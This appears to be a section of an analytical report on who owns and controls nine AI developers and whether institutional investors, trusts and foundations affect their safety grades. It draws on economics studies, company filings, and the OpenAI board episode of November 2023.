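AI developers responded to consumers much faster than to raters, partly because consumers asked for easier things. OpenAI could restore an old model by switching it back on. Raters ask for independent audits and measurable thresholds, which would take months even at a willing company. But publishing an existing whistleblowing policy takes no longer than editing a contract, and the rater still waited five months for part of such a policy.

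Consumers' demands were less specific than those of the Pentagon or the raters. The Pentagon wanted three words in a contract, and the Future of Life Institute lists recommendations for each company. People who deleted ChatGPT were protesting a donation, a military agreement or both, and a company can't tell from an uninstall which clause to rewrite. OpenAI could have found the missing clause in Amodei's statement, which a competitor had published before the boycott spread widely.

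## Who owns the developers, and whether it makes a difference

Customers can leave an AI developer, but shareholders can usually replace its directors, so over time a company's owners may matter more than any single campaign. Economists have tested whether responsible owners make companies behave better, mainly on matters such as pollution and working conditions, and two of their studies seem to contradict each other.

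### Whether responsible owners change companies

Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2019), in *Do institutional investors drive corporate social responsibility?*, studied companies in 41 countries. Those with more institutional investors, such as pension funds, asset managers and insurers, had higher environmental and social scores. This correlation doesn't by itself show that the investors raised the scores, because institutions may prefer to buy well-run companies.

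The financial crisis of 2008 offered a better test. Companies with high scores came through it in better shape, which showed investors that the scores had financial value. According to a summary by Bocconi University, where one of the four researchers works, companies with more institutional owners then pushed harder to improve. If institutions only picked good companies, the ones they already owned would have had no special reason to improve at that moment. This isn't conclusive, since companies with many institutional owners may also have found it easier to pay for improvements. European investors in particular had a positive effect, which suggests that they brought the norms of their home countries with them.

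Funds that market themselves as socially responsible are a small subset of these institutions. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that such funds hold companies with less pollution, more diverse boards, more satisfied employees and safer workplaces, but did not significantly change how those companies behaved. The result was the same when an outside shock altered how much money the funds had to invest, so a hidden difference between the companies is unlikely to explain it. Heath and colleagues also reported that 81% of these funds claim to press companies to improve, but found little evidence that the funds use shareholder proposals to do it, which they call "impact washing".

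Both findings can be true, partly because they concern investor groups of different sizes. Dyck and colleagues counted all institutions, which together can own a large part of a company. Funds with a social or environmental purpose hold only about 2% of investors' money, by the estimate Berk and van Binsbergen used, and a board can ignore a group that small. The groups also have different motives. Ordinary institutions pushed for change once the crisis had shown that it was profitable, whereas a responsible fund has already bought companies it approves of and has less to ask for.

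The two teams also measured different things. One used environmental and social scores, which data firms compile largely from what companies publish about their policies and results, while Heath and colleagues looked at conduct such as pollution. An owner can raise a company's score by getting it to write an environmental policy, even if its emissions don't fall. If the same holds for AI, institutional owners would affect what developers disclose before they affect what developers do, and they would push hardest after an event that showed the consequences of carelessness.

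No study of this size seems to have tested whether institutional ownership affects AI governance. Too few companies train advanced models for a study of developers alone. Researchers could instead study the hundreds of listed companies that use AI, comparing those whose institutional ownership rose for an unrelated reason, such as joining a share index, with similar companies that did not join. The results would apply more to a health insurer's AI guidelines than to a developer's tests for biological weapons risks.

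### Who controls each developer

The best available evidence on the nine graded developers themselves is a comparison of their ownership with their grades. The scores below are from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Developer | Score | Who controls it | Where its money comes from | What outside institutions can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | A trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of other votes | Amazon, Google and other suppliers; private funds; the public since November 2026 | Three directors and other general matters, always as a minority |
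| OpenAI | 2.28 | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Microsoft, SoftBank and other private investors | No public shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Alphabet, whose founders have 52.9% of the votes | Alphabet's profits | Alphabet's ballot, as a minority |
| Meta | 1.32 | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Meta's profits | Meta's ballot, as a minority |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Founders and managers with ties to Tsinghua University | Chinese technology companies, state-backed funds, and the public since January 2026 | The company's ballot |
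| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Alibaba, where a partnership of managers nominates most directors | Alibaba's profits | Alibaba's ballot, one vote per share |
| xAI | 0.65 | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | SpaceX's ballot, as a minority |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Mainly his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Nothing |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Its founders and private investors | Venture funds and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which took about 11% in 2025 | No public shareholders |

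The entries for Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are based on company filings or analyses of them. Outsiders depend on announcements and press reports for the private companies, and these give the least detail on DeepSeek and Mistral.

Institutional investors can, at least in theory, outvote the managers at Alibaba, and perhaps at Z.ai, but not at any other company in the table. Even at Alibaba, the partnership can appoint a temporary director if shareholders reject one of its nominees. Institutional investors can usually threaten to vote out a board, but they can rarely do so at the companies that build the most capable models.

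### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. Class A, which the public bought, carries one vote per share. Class N carries no votes and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry no right to profits and exist only to distribute control.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits, and the company pays them only for their service. Neil Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke is one of the trustees. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust itself can't dismiss Dario Amodei, though the directors it elects could.

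The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors and any shareholder proposal. The seven co-founders own the company that holds the share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to use it. Four people can therefore outvote all other shareholders on these matters. Anthropic's founders keep their votes when they sell down their stakes, whereas founders at Alphabet and Meta lose votes if they sell enough of their shares. Figures in BusinessToday put each founder's remaining stake at more than $18 billion and the seven stakes together at roughly 9% of the company.

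The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that if the trust and the founders disagreed, the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees vote through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Thezvi also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On this reading, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from investors and from a lone executive, but not from the founders and staff changing their minds together. The trust was in place when Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause in February 2026.

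Once most of the founders have left, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Class F share disappears and the board splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Hostile buyers would then need at least two elections to replace a majority of the board, but so would shareholders who wanted more safety.

Ordinary shareholders gained one right of their own when Anthropic listed. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Once such a corporation is listed, shareholders who together own $2 million of stock can sue to enforce that balance. At the first day's closing price that was about 21,000 shares, a small holding for a pension fund. Delaware judges give directors wide discretion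 in these cases, so a suit would probably succeed only after a flagrant failure. An investor could also use the right to argue that Anthropic had sacrificed too much profit for safety.

### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to the final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). By Anthropic's final count (2026), the public bought 1.127 billion shares in the November sale, about 8% of the company.

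Neither Amazon nor Google has a vote at Anthropic, but both have other kinds of influence. Sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. It warns investors that these companies may put their own needs first when computing power is scarce.

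Fixed bills like these could discourage a long pause more than any shareholder vote would. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the payments due in the next twelve months would take up all of its revenue before it paid any salaries. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale added tens of billions more. It can easily afford a delay of six weeks. A delay of several years would be much harder to afford, because its revenue depends on new models and the payments would still be due.

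Financial institutions invested in Anthropic long before the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* lists Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and funds linked to BlackRock among the participants in the September 2025 round. Any safety conditions they attached to their money are not public. The prospectus does not give their stakes and, according to Asianet Newsable, identifies only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders. Large managers must report their US holdings each quarter, so the first official figures for their Anthropic shares should appear in February 2027.

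### OpenAI's foundation and the test of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft then held about 27%, and later funding rounds have diluted both stakes.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the change on conditions, including that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than the balance Anthropic's directors must strike. A committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model. But when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising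 themselves.

There is one publicly known case of a nonprofit board using such power. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the company outright, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, which had no vote, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

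The dispute was not clearly about safety, so it is an imperfect test of what a trust or foundation would do about a dangerous model. But it shows that legal control gave the directors little power when the staff and the main supplier both opposed them. Stopping work on a model for a year would also put employees' pay at risk, because much of it comes in shares. Anthropic's rules give staff some of this power through their shares. Staff power could also lead to more caution, as pressure from staff seems to have done in September 2026.

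### What nine companies can show

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with a body that is supposed to put the mission ahead of profit, have the two highest grades. There is a 1 in 36 chance that a random ranking of the nine companies would put those two on top, so the pattern is suggestive, but other patterns in the same ranking are about as unlikely by chance.

| Pattern in the July 2026 ranking | Odds in a random ranking |
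| --- | --- |
| The two companies with a trust or foundation come first and second | 1 in 36 (2.8%) |
| The top four are all American | 1 in 25 (4.0%) |
| The three that began in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) come last | 1 in 84 (1.2%) |

These odds are only a rough guide, because anyone who looks through a table for patterns will find some. We can't separate the effect of ownership from those of country and age with these companies, because both developers with a trust or foundation are American and older than the three at the bottom. A French developer under a trust, or an American one from 2023 with a foundation, would help separate them, but the index contains neither.

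The effect of a developer's size is also hard to isolate. Safety tests need staff and computers, and Mistral has far less money than Google. But Meta and Alibaba are very large and score below Anthropic, and xAI had raised billions of dollars before its grade fell to an F.

The founders' beliefs are probably the hardest factor to separate from the effect of ownership. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their company with safety as its stated purpose. Founders with those beliefs would be likely to create a trust, and also to run more safety tests without one. Anthropic already had the highest grade in December 2024, before the trust chose most of the directors. Heath and colleagues found a similar problem with responsible funds, whose companies look good because the funds chose companies that were already good.

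Having public shareholders seems to make no difference to a company's grade. When the Institute sent its evidence to the reviewers in June 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai had listed shares and the other five did not. The listed companies averaged 1.27 and the private ones 1.28. The private companies are the two with the highest grades and the three with the lowest, so their average describes none of them well.

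Founder control doesn't predict the grade either. Alphabet and Meta have much the same share structure, yet Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta. Meta doubled its score between 2024 and 2026 while Zuckerberg kept control, so something other than ownership must explain the improvement.

Changes of ownership would be better evidence than a single ranking, and two developers went through one shortly before the 2026 grades. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January, between two editions of the index, and its score fell by 0.24. The scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose ownership had not changed in this way, fell by 0.33 on average, so the listing had no visible effect. SpaceX acquired xAI in February, but the reviewers graded a model that xAI had documented the previous November. Anthropic's listing will also be a weak test, since the founders and the trust will have as much control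 after it as before.

The grades are also a flawed test of whether ownership matters, because in 2025 one of the Institute's governance indicators was a company's structure and mandate. Having a trust or foundation could therefore raise a company's grade by itself. But if this is still one of the four governance indicators and they all count equally, moving from an F to an A+ on it would raise the overall score by only 0.18 points, less than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

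### What the largest investors ask for and how they vote

Some large investors have published what they expect of companies that develop or use AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's wealth fund, did so in August 2023. It asks boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be open about how their systems work, and managers to look for risks before harm occurs. Legal & General's asset management arm asks for much the same. These expectations are broad enough to apply to a bank that screens loans with AI as well as to a developer, and they don't set a level of danger at which a developer should stop.

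Both investors acted on these views in 2024, when they backed the unions' request that Apple report on its use of AI. Norway's fund also publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which gives other shareholders time to vote the same way.

The biggest managers of index funds have been much less willing to support such requests. BlackRock said it supported 20 of 493 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024, about 4%, and Vanguard said it supported none of about 400 in the United States that season. Requests about AI misinformation normally count as social proposals, so Vanguard very probably opposed the ones at Meta and Alphabet. Both managers argued that many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did. If index managers holding a fifth of Amazon's shares voted against the 2026 request on data centers and climate goals, its 18.4% support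 would mean that about 23% of the other shares backed it.

Outside shareholders use their votes on matters of their own rights. Glass Lewis estimates that a majority of Meta's independent shareholders wanted a vote on executive pay every year instead of every three years. No AI proposal in 2026 came close to that level of support.

Index managers also have a legal reason not to press companies too hard. In February 2025 the staff of the US securities regulator said that an investor with more than 5% of a company might have to file longer and more frequent disclosures if it pressed management to change, for example by tying its vote for a director to an environmental or social demand. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the rule. Both own more than 5% of many of the largest American companies, so they now have to be more careful about making specific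 requests.

If Dyck and colleagues are right that institutions push harder after certain shocks, Meta may provide one. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Institutions now know how much ignoring that kind of warning can cost, but they will still need Zuckerberg's vote to pass anything at Meta's next meeting.
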